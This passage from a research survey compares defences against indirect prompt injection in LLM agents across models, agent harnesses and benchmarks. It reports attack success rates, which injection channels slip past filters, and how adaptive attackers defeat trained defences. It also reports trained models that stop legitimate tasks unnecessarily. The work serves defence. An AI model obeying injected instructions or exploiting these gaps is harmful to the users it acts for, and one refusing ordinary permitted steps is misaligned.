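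The revised recipe worked against fixed attacks on every base model they tried. These are the AgentDojo results for four of them, with the ASR as a share of attacked cases:

| Base model | ASR before training | ASR after training | R | Benign utility before | Benign utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.87 | 59.8% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 26.7% | 2.2% | 0.92 | 89.7% | 87.6% |
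| Llama-4-Scout | 4.9% | 1.2% | 0.76 | 56.7% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% | 0.7% | 0.79 | 43.3% | 42.3% |

The harness repeated the user's request after each tool result in all of these runs, so the "before" column does not quite show a bare model. Even so, R is similar across models whose baselines differ by a factor of almost eight.

The training answers transfer to other models less well than the training method does. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B on answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, the ASR on AgentDojo was 7.7% and utility was 57.7%, compared with 1.9% and 84.5% when they trained it on its own answers. A team with a new model should therefore use that model to generate new answers. The computation is modest, taking seven hours on eight high-end processors for the 70-billion-parameter model.

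Other teams have had less success with the recipe. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, also applied it to Qwen3.6-27B. They measured the same undefended ASR on AgentDojo, 26.7%, but a defended ASR of 5.5%, which gives R = 0.79, compared with 0.92 in the other attempt. On a different benchmark, they also trained an attacker against each model, and it succeeded in 94.0% of cases against the defended model and 97.9% against the undefended one. A recipe that works on another model against fixed attacks may therefore still offer almost no protection against an attacker who adapts.

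### Learning from an undisturbed copy

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAISED* that SecAlign's training objective is one reason the model loses utility. The objective rewards widening the gap between the good answer and the bad one, which can happen even when both become less likely, as long as the bad one loses probability faster. The objective therefore doesn't keep the model close to its old behaviour when there is no attack.

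Dhouib and colleagues also noticed that trained models sometimes stopped before finishing legitimate tasks. In one example, a user asks the agent to change a password, and a tool emails a verification code. The untrained model reads the code and finishes the task, but the trained one asks the user for the code. Training had repeatedly penalised the model for following instructions in tool results and did little to encourage following the useful ones. One model trained with SecAlign left four of seven such tasks unfinished. The tasks were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

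RAISED instead uses self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a frozen copy of itself. The frozen copy first invents small tool-use tasks, including many that require the agent to act on guidance from a tool. It solves them, and a program checks the solutions. In a separate call, the same model writes injections for some of the tool results without seeing the user's request. The trainable copy then reads the same task, sometimes with the injections and sometimes without, and learns to predict what the frozen copy wrote when there were none. The training minimises

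L(θ) = E Σᵢ D_KL( qᵢ ‖ p_θ(· | h′ᵢ) )

Here qᵢ is the frozen copy's probability distribution for the next token at position i, given the clean text. The trainable copy's distribution is p_θ, and h′ᵢ is the preceding text it is given, either clean or injected. D_KL measures how far apart the two distributions are and equals zero if they match. E averages over the training tasks. The loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour on clean text and, when the text contains an injection, trains it to act as though the injection were absent.

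Dhouib and colleagues compared this with SecAlign++, their name for the revised SecAlign recipe, and with three wrappers: sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after each tool result; the delimiting version of spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues advised against; and PromptGuard 2, Meta's detector. The table gives the AgentDojo results in percent. For the trained defences, the figure after ± is the standard deviation over three training runs with different random seeds.

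| Defence | Gemma-4-12B: ASR | Utility | Nemotron-3-Nano: ASR | Utility | Qwen3.8-27B: ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 84.5 | 11.7 | 48.5 | 5.8 | 88.7 |
| Sandwiching | 34.1 | 83.5 | 6.3 | 44.3 | 3.8 | 89.7 |
| Spotlighting | 43.9 | 80.4 | 11.4 | 47.4 | 0.9 | 89.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 16.1 | 84.5 | 5.7 | 49.5 | 2.7 | 88.7 |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 77.3 ± 2.2 | 4.0 ± 0.7 | 50.2 ± 1.0 | 1.9 ± 0.1 | 88.7 ± 1.7 |
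| RAISED | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 50.2 ± 1.3 | 0.9 ± 0.4 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |

RAISED reduced the attack success rate to 1% or less on all three models, which differ a good deal in architecture and initial vulnerability. It lost one point of utility on Gemma, or about one of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. SecAlign++ lost about seven tasks on Gemma and none on the other two models, so testing it only on Qwen would have missed this loss. On AgentDyn, where agents often have to follow legitimate third-party instructions, SecAlign++ cut Gemma's utility from 61.7% to 45.6%, while RAISED kept it at 60.0%.

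The spread over seeds shows how much the results vary between training runs, but not how much they would change with other tasks. On some measures this variation is large. For example, RAISED's attack success rate for Gemma on AgentDyn was 1.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

The comparison with SecAlign++ also depends on the length of training. Dhouib and colleagues trained it on 5,008 examples in one pass, whereas Chen and colleagues used 19,157 examples and three passes. When Dhouib and colleagues doubled the training on Nemotron, the model's ASR on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, close to RAISED's, but its score on MBPP, a test of short programming problems, fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. On Gemma and Qwen, longer training mostly reduced utility without making the models safer. The amount of training therefore has to be tuned for each model, using measures of both security and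 utility.

Self-distillation doesn't explain all of RAISED's advantage either. When Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma on RAISED's tasks with a SecAlign-style objective, the ASR matched RAISED's on both benchmarks, and utility on AgentDojo was only slightly lower, at 82.2%. The choice of training tasks therefore seems to explain much of the difference on AgentDojo. Dhouib and colleagues make no claim about adaptive attacks. They tried one automated attacker, but for most models and defences it never found a successful attack to learn from, and they rightly didn't count this as evidence of safety.

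### New attacks on familiar tasks

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, trained a model against a changing set of attacks rather than a fixed one. In each round of their method, CoDeL, a search program finds injections that still work against the current model, favouring those that take several turns to divert the agent. The model then trains on the cases where it failed, with separate rewards for resisting the injection and for making progress on the user's task.

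CoDeL was used to train two base models separately. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 36.4% to 4.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 18.9% to 5.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, and both models completed more ordinary tasks. Because each model had its own training, these results are evidence that the training recipe works on both models, not that a defence trained on one would protect another. Llama trained with the revised SecAlign recipe had a lower ASR, 2.5%, but completed 45.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 81.9% with CoDeL.

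Yang and colleagues also tested the trained model on attacks held out from training, using AutoDojo and ASPI, two suites that adapt their injections to the defence. The attack success rates were 8.1% and 12.4%, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for the revised SecAlign recipe. Both suites build on AgentDojo, which CoDeL used for training, so the tasks weren't new to the model. The comparison also doesn't include an undefended model, so R can't be calculated.

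SecAlign reduced utility much more in this study than in Chen and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues reported losses of about two points or less on the three additional models in their table, but Yang and colleagues' version lowered utility by 18 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 27 on Llama-3.1-8B. Rival teams have less reason to tune a baseline carefully, which may explain some of the difference. But a company that applies a published recipe to its own model is in much the same position, so it could see similar losses.

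### Keeping the wrapper and changing the model

Dhouib and colleagues' table also shows what happens when a wrapper stays the same and the model changes. The values of R for AgentDojo are:

| Wrapper | Gemma-4-12B | Nemotron-3-Nano | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Spotlighting | −0.11 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Spotlighting did as well as RAISED on Qwen, had no effect on Nemotron and made Gemma slightly more vulnerable. The pattern was the same on AgentDyn. A prompt-level defence only works if the model follows the added instruction more reliably than the attacker's, and models evidently differ in this. *INFUSE* (2026) found that delimiters lowered attack success on all five models it tested, so the failure on Gemma isn't universal.

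PromptGuard's protection was much steadier across models, as expected, since the detector reads the same tool results whichever model follows and should flag about the same ones. The loss of completed user tasks varied more. The harness replaced each flagged result entirely, including the parts the user needed, and the share of user tasks completed under attack fell by 21 percentage points on Gemma and Qwen but by 5 on Nemotron, which completed fewer tasks even without the defence.

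Detectors do not always carry over to other models. Yang and colleagues tested a different detector, PIGuard, on AgentDojo. It cut the ASR from 36.4% to 17.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, but with Llama-3.1-8B the ASR rose from 18.9% to 22.9%. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter outside text, had R = 0.14 with Qwen and R = 0.55 with Llama. The Llama result is better, but PromptArmor also cut that model's benign utility from 72.7% to 21.3%.

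Neither study included a policy-enforcement system like CaMeL or Progent. A weaker model inside such a system would probably write worse plans or policies, so changing the model could well affect the system's utility more than its security.

### Attacks that people found on 13 models

All of these comparisons ran the same fixed attacks on every model. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena offers the best evidence of how much using fixed attacks matters. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Their main results cover 37 of the scenarios and exclude four pilots.

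Participants saw each model under a random name, and the model selected by default was also random, so reputation had little influence on which models they attacked. They could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging. In most scenarios, a program judged whether the model had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the action was concealed from the user. The organisers asked vendors to turn off separate filters, so the results mostly reflect the models themselves.

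Some attacks succeeded against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Kimi K2 was at 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.5%. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios. The number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

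Dziemian and colleagues then tested attack transfer. They took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran each one once on all 13 models and two additional ones. (Models that could not process images got 2,449.) They arranged the results in a matrix, with a row for the model on which participants had found an attack and a column for the model on which it was rerun. Some of the rows look like this:

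| Attacks found on | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack that beat a resistant model usually had a good chance against a weak one, but the reverse was rarely true. For example, no attack gathered on Qwen3 VL would have beaten Opus, but attacks gathered on Opus would have beaten Qwen3 VL at least half the time.

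The full set of 2,679 attacks also has this problem. Only 44 were gathered on Opus, compared with 344 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 315 on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, so Opus's overall rate of 2.5% depends heavily on how many attacks came from each model. A test set gathered on weak models makes a strong model look more resistant than it is, and it does the same for a defence tested on that strong model.

The organisers published 95 attacks that had succeeded on Qwen3 VL. They chose attacks that had not worked on any closed model, so that publication would be safe. Outsiders who ran them on a closed model would therefore expect an ASR near zero with or without a defence, so the test would not show whether the defence worked.

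Dziemian and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that an attacker who breaks the most robust model can probably break all the others. They suggest that such attacks exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. One family of attacks worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which supports this explanation.

The 44 attacks on Opus may also have transferred well because of the scenarios they came from, even if their wording was nothing special. They came from the minority of scenarios in which anyone had beaten Opus, and those scenarios may be easy for attackers on every model. Participants could also refine an attack on several models before it worked on Opus, which might have helped it transfer. Separating these effects would require comparing attacks from strong and weak models within the same scenario. The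 practical lesson about test sets holds under either explanation.

### Replaying old attacks

Automated attacks can transfer even less well. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a program used the gradients of Qwen3-4B to find strings of text that made injections succeed. The researchers then tried the strings on other models, using 20 pairs of tasks where the strings had worked on Qwen3-4B. Strings fitted to a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B, but less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

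Sometimes a replayed attack fails because of a defence that the tester has overlooked. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed attacks developed against other models, and only 7.0% worked without the new defence. But the recorded scenario contained two warnings against injected instructions, and either one was enough to keep the rate low. When both were removed, 25.4% of the attacks worked, so these older prompt-level defences explained much of the apparent failure to transfer.

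A tester who can't refit the attacks to the new model can at least start from ones that beat a model about as resistant.

### How SecAlign-70B did in the Arena

SecAlign-70B, the defended version of Llama-3.3-70B, was one of the 13 models in the Arena. Meta helped the organisers host it. It could not process images, so it took part in 29 of the 37 main scenarios. It had done very well against fixed attacks, with attack success rates of 1.9% on AgentDojo and 0.5% on InjecAgent.

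People had much less trouble breaking SecAlign-70B. The transfer set includes 217 attacks that succeeded against it, about as many as the 211 against Kimi K2. Because the organisers took at most nine per scenario, participants must have beaten it in at least 25 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues count it among the open-weight models, which they describe as generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families.

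This does not show that the defence failed, because the undefended Llama-3.3-70B was not in the competition and there is no baseline from which to calculate R. Attacks on the undefended model might have succeeded 5% of the time or 30%. In Chen and colleagues' tests it was quite vulnerable, with an ASR of 53.8% on InjecAgent, so the training may well have helped. The ranking compares SecAlign-70B with models that have different architectures, training data and makers, any of which could explain its place.

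Running the transfer set on Llama-3.3-70B now would only partly fill the gap. The set contains 217 attacks that people found on the defended model and none that they found on the undefended one, so the results would make the defence look worse than it is. A fair comparison would have required entering both versions in the competition under random names.

### Whether better models are safer

The Arena gives little evidence that upgrading to a more capable model would make a company safer from injections. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's ASR with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of r = −0.31 (p = 0.3). The negative sign suggests that more capable models were slightly safer. But with 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with anything from a strong protective effect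 to a mild harmful one.

A model's maker seems to matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but Gemini's attack success rate was nearly twice Kimi's. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were safer, but Haiku ran with its reasoning mode on and the other two with it off, which may account for some of the difference.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite trend in three undefended Llama models, where the most capable one had the highest ASR on every benchmark they compared. Debenedetti and colleagues had seen a similar trend in AgentDojo. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the Arena results, because a more capable model follows instructions better, including the attacker's, unless its developer has trained it to ignore those. The companies behind the strongest models in the Arena may have done more of that training.

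There is even less evidence on reasoning. Most models in the Arena ran with reasoning off, and only the transfer set compared the two settings: 30% of attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. Participants had found 211 of those attacks on the reasoning version, which probably raised its rate, so the real benefit could be larger, but one model is too few to support a general rule. Chen and colleagues trained and tested their defended Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning off, so a company that turns reasoning on would be using the defence in a setting where it hasn't been tested.

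All 13 models in the Arena date from 2025, so their exact ranking is now mainly of historical interest. In the transfer test, 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, one of two models the organisers added for that test, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had found 344 of the attacks on the older model and none on the newer one, so the choice of attacks partly explains this difference too. Recent models can still be vulnerable. Gemma-4-12B is newer than any model in the Arena, but 39.5% of the attacks in Dhouib and colleagues' AgentDojo tests worked on it when it had no defence.

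Whether a newer model is more resistant also depends on the task. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the ASR on AgentDojo was 20.4% for GPT-4o and 0.2% for GPT-5. On SEP, a benchmark of documents containing stray but harmless instructions, it rose from 37.4% to 52.6%. An attack on SEP counts as successful if any of six versions works. Companies may have concentrated on preventing harmful tool calls rather than on resisting harmless requests, which would be reasonable for an email assistant. But a team that uses the model to summarise documents without tools could find the newer one easier to manipulate.

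## Testing the defence in other agent programs

A company can also keep its model and change the harness, for instance from a small in-house program to a commercial coding tool. A defence built for the old harness may not cover the text and actions that matter in the new one.

### What a harness changes

A harness runs the agent loop and controls the model's access to the shell, files and network (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *ActPlane*). Both functions can affect whether an injection works.

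Agent programs differ in how they prompt the model. Mini-SWE-Agent, a lightweight harness common in research, tells the model to write a thought and then a single shell command. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI offer the model structured tools instead. Harnesses can also pass a project's instruction file directly to the model. If an attacker edits that file, the model receives the attacker's text as project rules, and a defence that marks only tool results will miss it.

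Policy enforcement is the defence that depends most on the tool format. A Progent rule such as "allow Slack messages if the recipient is the user" needs a Slack tool with a recipient field. In Mini-SWE-Agent, the same message would be part of a free-form shell command, so the defence would first have to determine what the command does.

Many harnesses have their own permission checks. Claude Code's hooks and Codex's approval policies can compare each tool call with fixed patterns before it runs. Such a check covers the command but not everything the command triggers. Zheng and colleagues replayed 190 coding sessions, including some in which an action that broke a project rule was hidden in a file that looked harmless. Pattern checks on tool calls handled almost none of these hidden violations correctly.

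Harnesses also label outside text differently, and some may place tool output in entries marked as the user's, which would break SecAlign's condition that outside text arrives in a separate data slot. The defence in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) had to account for this possibility in its design.

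Finally, a harness limits how many turns an agent may take and how much it may spend. If the limit ends a run before the agent reaches the injection, the attack fails with or without the defence.

The harness can affect how often attacks succeed. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from SecAlign's, tested GPT-5.2 in two harnesses on the same 1,998 indirect attacks, which included hostile tool descriptions as well as hostile emails and files. The attack success rate was 46.7% in the OpenAI Agents SDK and 35.6% in OpenClaw. The gap was large for office workflows (63.1% against 26.1%), almost absent for legal work (66.2% against 65.0%) and slightly reversed for browsing (24.8% against 27.6%).

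They suggest that the OpenAI Agents SDK often carried out a harmful action before refusing it, probably because it issues several tool calls in one batch. But they had also tuned the attacks on a stand-in agent, such as GPT-5.1 in that same SDK, and kept those that worked, so the attacks may have suited the SDK better than OpenClaw. They also ran the comparison without an added defence, so it gives two baselines but no value of R.

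### Comparing defences in a single harness

*INFUSE* is the broadest comparison of defences in one harness. It has 40 terminal tasks, such as fixing bugs and configuring builds, and 56 attacks, whose goals range from stealing credentials to installing malicious packages. The injections appear in file names, file contents, settings, archives or terminal output. The agent works in an isolated container, and its only tool is a shell that takes one command per turn. A language model judged whether attacks succeeded, and the average ASR across 19 undefended models was 19.6% of attacked runs.

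To test the defences, the researchers ran five models on 20 attacks and the ten tasks on which agents were most vulnerable. This raised the undefended ASR to 58.2%, so the table shows performance on hard cases rather than on the whole benchmark.

| Defence | What it does | Mean ASR | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% | |
| Added instructions | Tells the model to follow only the user's bracketed task, with a reminder after every result | 14.3% | 0.75 |
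| Delimiters | Marks where each result came from and warns against following instructions in it | 25.7% | 0.56 |
| Paraphrasing | Has the model rewrite each result as neutral facts | 41.9% | 0.28 |
| Qwen Guard | Screens results with a chat-safety classifier | 43.8% | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard | Screens results with a chat-safety classifier | 44.0% | 0.24 |

Although the averages don't show it, paraphrasing raised the ASR by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 for Qwen2.5-14B. Four of the five models were tested with the first three defences on only seven of the ten tasks. Those seven had the highest ASRs in the full benchmark, so omitting the other three probably didn't make these defences look more effective.

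The defences' effect on task completion under attack depended on the model. Added instructions raised completion by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 for GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it by 16.9 for Gemma-3-12B. Delimiters lowered it by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini. A gain may only mean that the injection no longer distracted the agent. *INFUSE* did not test the defences without an attack, so their effect on task completion in normal use remains unknown.

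A defence may not give the same result even in the same agent program. Kashyap and colleagues used Mini-SWE-Agent, as *INFUSE* did, and attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-5.1 in 97.3% of their scenarios. The rate was still 97.3% with delimiters and was 96.4% with an added instruction. Their model and attacks differed from those in *INFUSE*, and they counted an attack as successful in a scenario if any of five runs succeeded. Their added instruction appeared only in the system prompt, whereas the version in *INFUSE* repeated its reminder after every command.

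### Policies and trained models in a shell

The *INFUSE* researchers also adapted two policy-enforcement systems to the shell. Their version of Progent breaks each command into parts and checks them against a list of permissions derived from the user's task. Porting all of CaMeL would have meant replacing the agent loop, so they built a simpler "CaMeL-style" check, which fixes a data-flow policy before the agent reads anything from outside. Each model faced 200 combinations of attack and task:

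| Model | ASR: no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
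| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

Neither system detectably lowered the ASR, and Progent clearly raised it for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although that model's baseline may be too low because a cost cap cut many of its runs short. Progent also prevented most of the useful work on three of the four models with utility data.

These ASRs may be the wrong measure for policy enforcement. The judge reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so it can count a run as compromised because the agent adopted the attacker's goal, even if the policy then blocked the harmful command. Progent and CaMeL are designed only to block such commands. Kashyap and colleagues instead checked for traces that a completed attack leaves behind, and in their tests CaMeL cut GPT-5.1's ASR from 97.3% to 45.2%. The two versions of CaMeL also differ, so scoring may explain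 only part of the contrast. Still, the table is weak evidence that policies fail to prevent harm in a shell. It better supports the conclusion that a rough adaptation can make an agent much less useful.

Meta SecAlign, the trained defence, did better. On 400 combinations, the 8-billion-parameter version had an ASR of 11.5%, compared with 25.8% for the Llama model it came from. The 70-billion version had an ASR of 7.8%, compared with 29.6% for its Llama model. R was therefore 0.55 for the smaller version and 0.74 for the larger, which had reached 0.87 on AgentDojo. The tasks, attacks and harness all changed between the two tests, so it is unclear which caused the difference. Still, the training clearly had some effect in a harness that gives the model only a shell. *INFUSE* reports no task-completion rates for these runs, so part of the reduction could be due to a less capable agent.

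### Replaying attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI

The *INFUSE* team then took attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent and replayed them in Claude Code or Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Of the 456 replays, 102 (22.4%) succeeded. The table's baseline is the ASR in Mini-SWE-Agent on the 20 attacks from which the team chose the successful cases.

| Harness and model | Baseline ASR | Attacks replayed | Still worked |
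|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.5% | 25 | 28.0% |
| Claude Code, GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 122 | 18.9% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3 Flash | 53.0% | 98 | 35.7% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 118 | 21.2% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-Nano | 11.6% | 43 | 9.3% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 50 | 16.0% |

The researchers replayed only attacks that had already worked in Mini-SWE-Agent. Some of these had worked by chance and would have failed on a second try there too. The 78% failure rate in the commercial harnesses therefore overstates the share of attacks that the harnesses themselves stopped.

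Let p be the chance that a particular attack works on any one run in the original harness. If the tester keeps only the attacks that worked once, the expected share that work again in the same harness is

S = E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

where E is the average over all the attacks before selection and Var is the variance. Suppose every attack has a 50% chance. Of 100 attacks, about 50 work the first time, and about 25 of those work again. Half of the attacks have "failed to transfer" although nothing changed. If instead half of the attacks always work and the rest never do, all 50 work again. S therefore lies somewhere between the baseline ASR and 100%.

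For GPT-4o-mini in Claude Code, S is between 46.5% and 100%, and the replay rate was 18.9%. If the runs were independent and the baseline covers the same pool of attacks, changing the harness therefore cut the success rate of these attacks by between 59% and 81%. For GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, the replay rate of 16.0% is no lower than the baseline of 15.0%, so luck alone could explain the whole drop. The same is true of Claude Haiku 4.5, and very nearly of GPT-5-Nano.

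Luck probably explains less than this. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's output more repeatable, so S is likely to be well above the baseline. Only a rerun in Mini-SWE-Agent would show how far above, and *INFUSE* doesn't report one. Its nearest control changed how the harness reached the model, which shifted the ASR by 2.5 points. But *INFUSE* doesn't report how many cases this control covered, and an overall rate can stay level while many individual attacks switch between success and failure. Errors by the judge add to the problem, because some of the original "successes" may not have been real. The Arena's transfer tests by Dziemian and colleagues also started from attacks selected for success, so they need the same caution.

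Even the part of the drop that the harness caused may not reflect better security. GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of the users' tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 54.0% on the 200 undefended combinations in Mini-SWE-Agent. As in WASP, some attacks may have failed only because the agent was too weak to carry them out. GPT-4o-mini also accounts for 240 of the 456 replays, so the pooled figure depends more on this older model than on current ones.

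The replay also included no attacks that had failed in Mini-SWE-Agent but might work in Claude Code, so it can't show which harness is safer overall.

The replay's main limitation is that it measured only whether attacks transfer. The new harnesses ran without any of the defences from the earlier comparison, so the result doesn't show whether added instructions would still cut the ASR by three quarters in Claude Code. Testing that would require running a new set of attacks in both harnesses, with and without the defence.

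### When the injection enters by another channel

A defence can fail in a new agent program because the injection arrives by a route the defence doesn't cover. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, calls this surface mismatch. Wang put a unique marker string in each injection and tracked it through 950 runs with five models. In the two-agent version of the test, the first agent reads a web page or document and writes a summary to a shared memory, and the second reads the memory and sends a report. The marker shows whether the injection reached the first agent, the memory, the second agent or an outgoing message.

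Whether an attack worked could depend solely on the channel that carried the injection. With DeepSeek Chat, none of 24 attacks worked when the injection was in memory from the start, but all 8 worked when it arrived in a tool result. Wang suspects that the model treats live tool results as more reliable than stored records. If so, the same model could look safe in a harness that supplies old notes from memory and defenceless in one that fetches them with a tool.

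A model's role may also affect whether the attack succeeds. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first agent, its summaries never carried the injection into the memory. When it was the second agent and read a memory written by GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in two of three runs. Three runs are weak evidence, but they are a reason to test a model in every role that the harness gives it.

Wang also tried simple versions of three defences on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, separately and together. None stopped any attacks that came through tool results or passed from one agent to the other. According to Wang, the delimiters surrounded documents, but the injection came in a function's response, and the detector examined outgoing requests, but the injection was in incoming text. The keyword filter on memory writes could not catch text that was in memory before the session began.

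This explanation doesn't cover every failure, because a filter can also miss injections in a channel it checks. When the first agent summarises a hostile web page, the injection passes through a memory write, where the filter should have been able to catch it, but the attacks still succeeded. With PDF files, the same filter stopped all six attacks on DeepSeek, all of which would be expected to work without it.

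The evidence is also limited. Every scenario used the same kind of task, summarising something and sending the result. Wang reports eight runs per cell, but the 80 defended text runs are too few to cover every combination of model, channel and defence eight times.

Anyone moving a defence to a new harness can use the marker method to test it. The tester puts a harmless marker in every channel the harness offers (tool results, memory, instruction files, messages from other agents) and checks that each marker passes through the defence. This is easy in Mini-SWE-Agent, where everything arrives as shell output, but harder in a harness with many tools and a memory, which has more channels the tester could miss.

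### Enforcing rules in the operating system

A defence can depend less on the harness if its rules are enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system. Local programs need the kernel to open files, start other programs or send data over a network, whatever prompt or tool format the harness uses.

Kashyap and colleagues built Argus on this idea. It records the user's request from the command line or another trusted input and identifies the files and servers it names. It then monitors the agent and every program the agent starts. Argus holds risky operations, such as sending data out or deleting an existing file, until a rule or a separate language model approves them. It also tracks programs that have read sensitive files. If one of them tries to contact a server the user didn't name, Argus checks the attempt again, even if the server is on a general list of permitted servers. When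 Argus rejects an operation, it ends only the program responsible, so the agent can try another way.

Argus needs no changes to the harness, and Kashyap and colleagues describe it as independent of the model and the agent framework. They tested it with four models:

| Model | ASR without Argus | ASR with Argus | R | Benign runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0.55 | 0% |
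| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 0.50 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 0.35 | 27.9% |

The rates are shares of 111 attack scenarios, 15 of which put the attack in the user's own request. The 44.1% for GPT-5.1 with Argus comes from the paper's results for each group of attacks, because its headline figure of 38.9% includes 15 further scenarios that the other rates leave out. Argus reduced utility by less than one point on average, but its protection varied a good deal by model and by attack. With GPT-5.1, it stopped every attack meant to run an attacker's command, but 80% of those meant to leak data through searches succeeded, because at the kernel level they closely resemble ordinary work.

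All of these tests used one harness, Mini-SWE-Agent. The claim that Argus does not depend on the harness is therefore based on its design, and no experiment has yet confirmed it.

ActPlane, the kernel-level system of Zheng and colleagues, has run in more harnesses, but on different problems. They used Codex for the recorded coding sessions, two harnesses for a set of 21 coding tasks, and OpenHands for 361 safety tasks. Without ActPlane, 106 of the OpenHands tasks ended unsafely, and ActPlane prevented 78 of those outcomes. But the harmful request was in the task itself, which a language model read in advance to write the rules. With an indirect injection, the task would look innocent, and the model would write the rules without seeing the harmful request.

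*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lets a person decide in advance which files an agent may read, and which it may read only if it then loses network access. All 570 test runs passed. They were scripted checks of 19 properties, for instance that a program can't escape the restriction by passing data through another program. The runs show that the mechanism works as designed, but they involved no live agent and therefore no harness.

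Even a defence that runs in the kernel depends partly on the harness, because the agent has to learn why its action was blocked. When ActPlane returned an explanation, 86 of 114 rule violations ended with the agent complying. When it returned only an error message, the number fell to 27. A harness that hides or shortens the explanation could lose much of that benefit.

Argus also runs only on Linux and doesn't cover browser agents. It assumes that all of the agent's work happens in one family of processes, so it can't follow an attack across separately running agents. If an email assistant sends mail through an online service, the harmful step happens on the service's computers. Argus authorises network traffic by destination, which can't separate a message to the attacker from a message to the user's manager because both go to the same mail server.

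## Testing the defence on other tasks and benchmarks

A defence can also fail when only the agent's tasks change. An email assistant that at first summarised messages might later read long reports, pay invoices or carry out the steps in a colleague's email. The text and the attacker's goals are then different, and the user may need the agent to follow instructions that the defence would remove. Researchers usually look for such failures by running the defence on several benchmarks, although benchmarks often differ in more than their tasks.

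### Eight defences on four benchmarks

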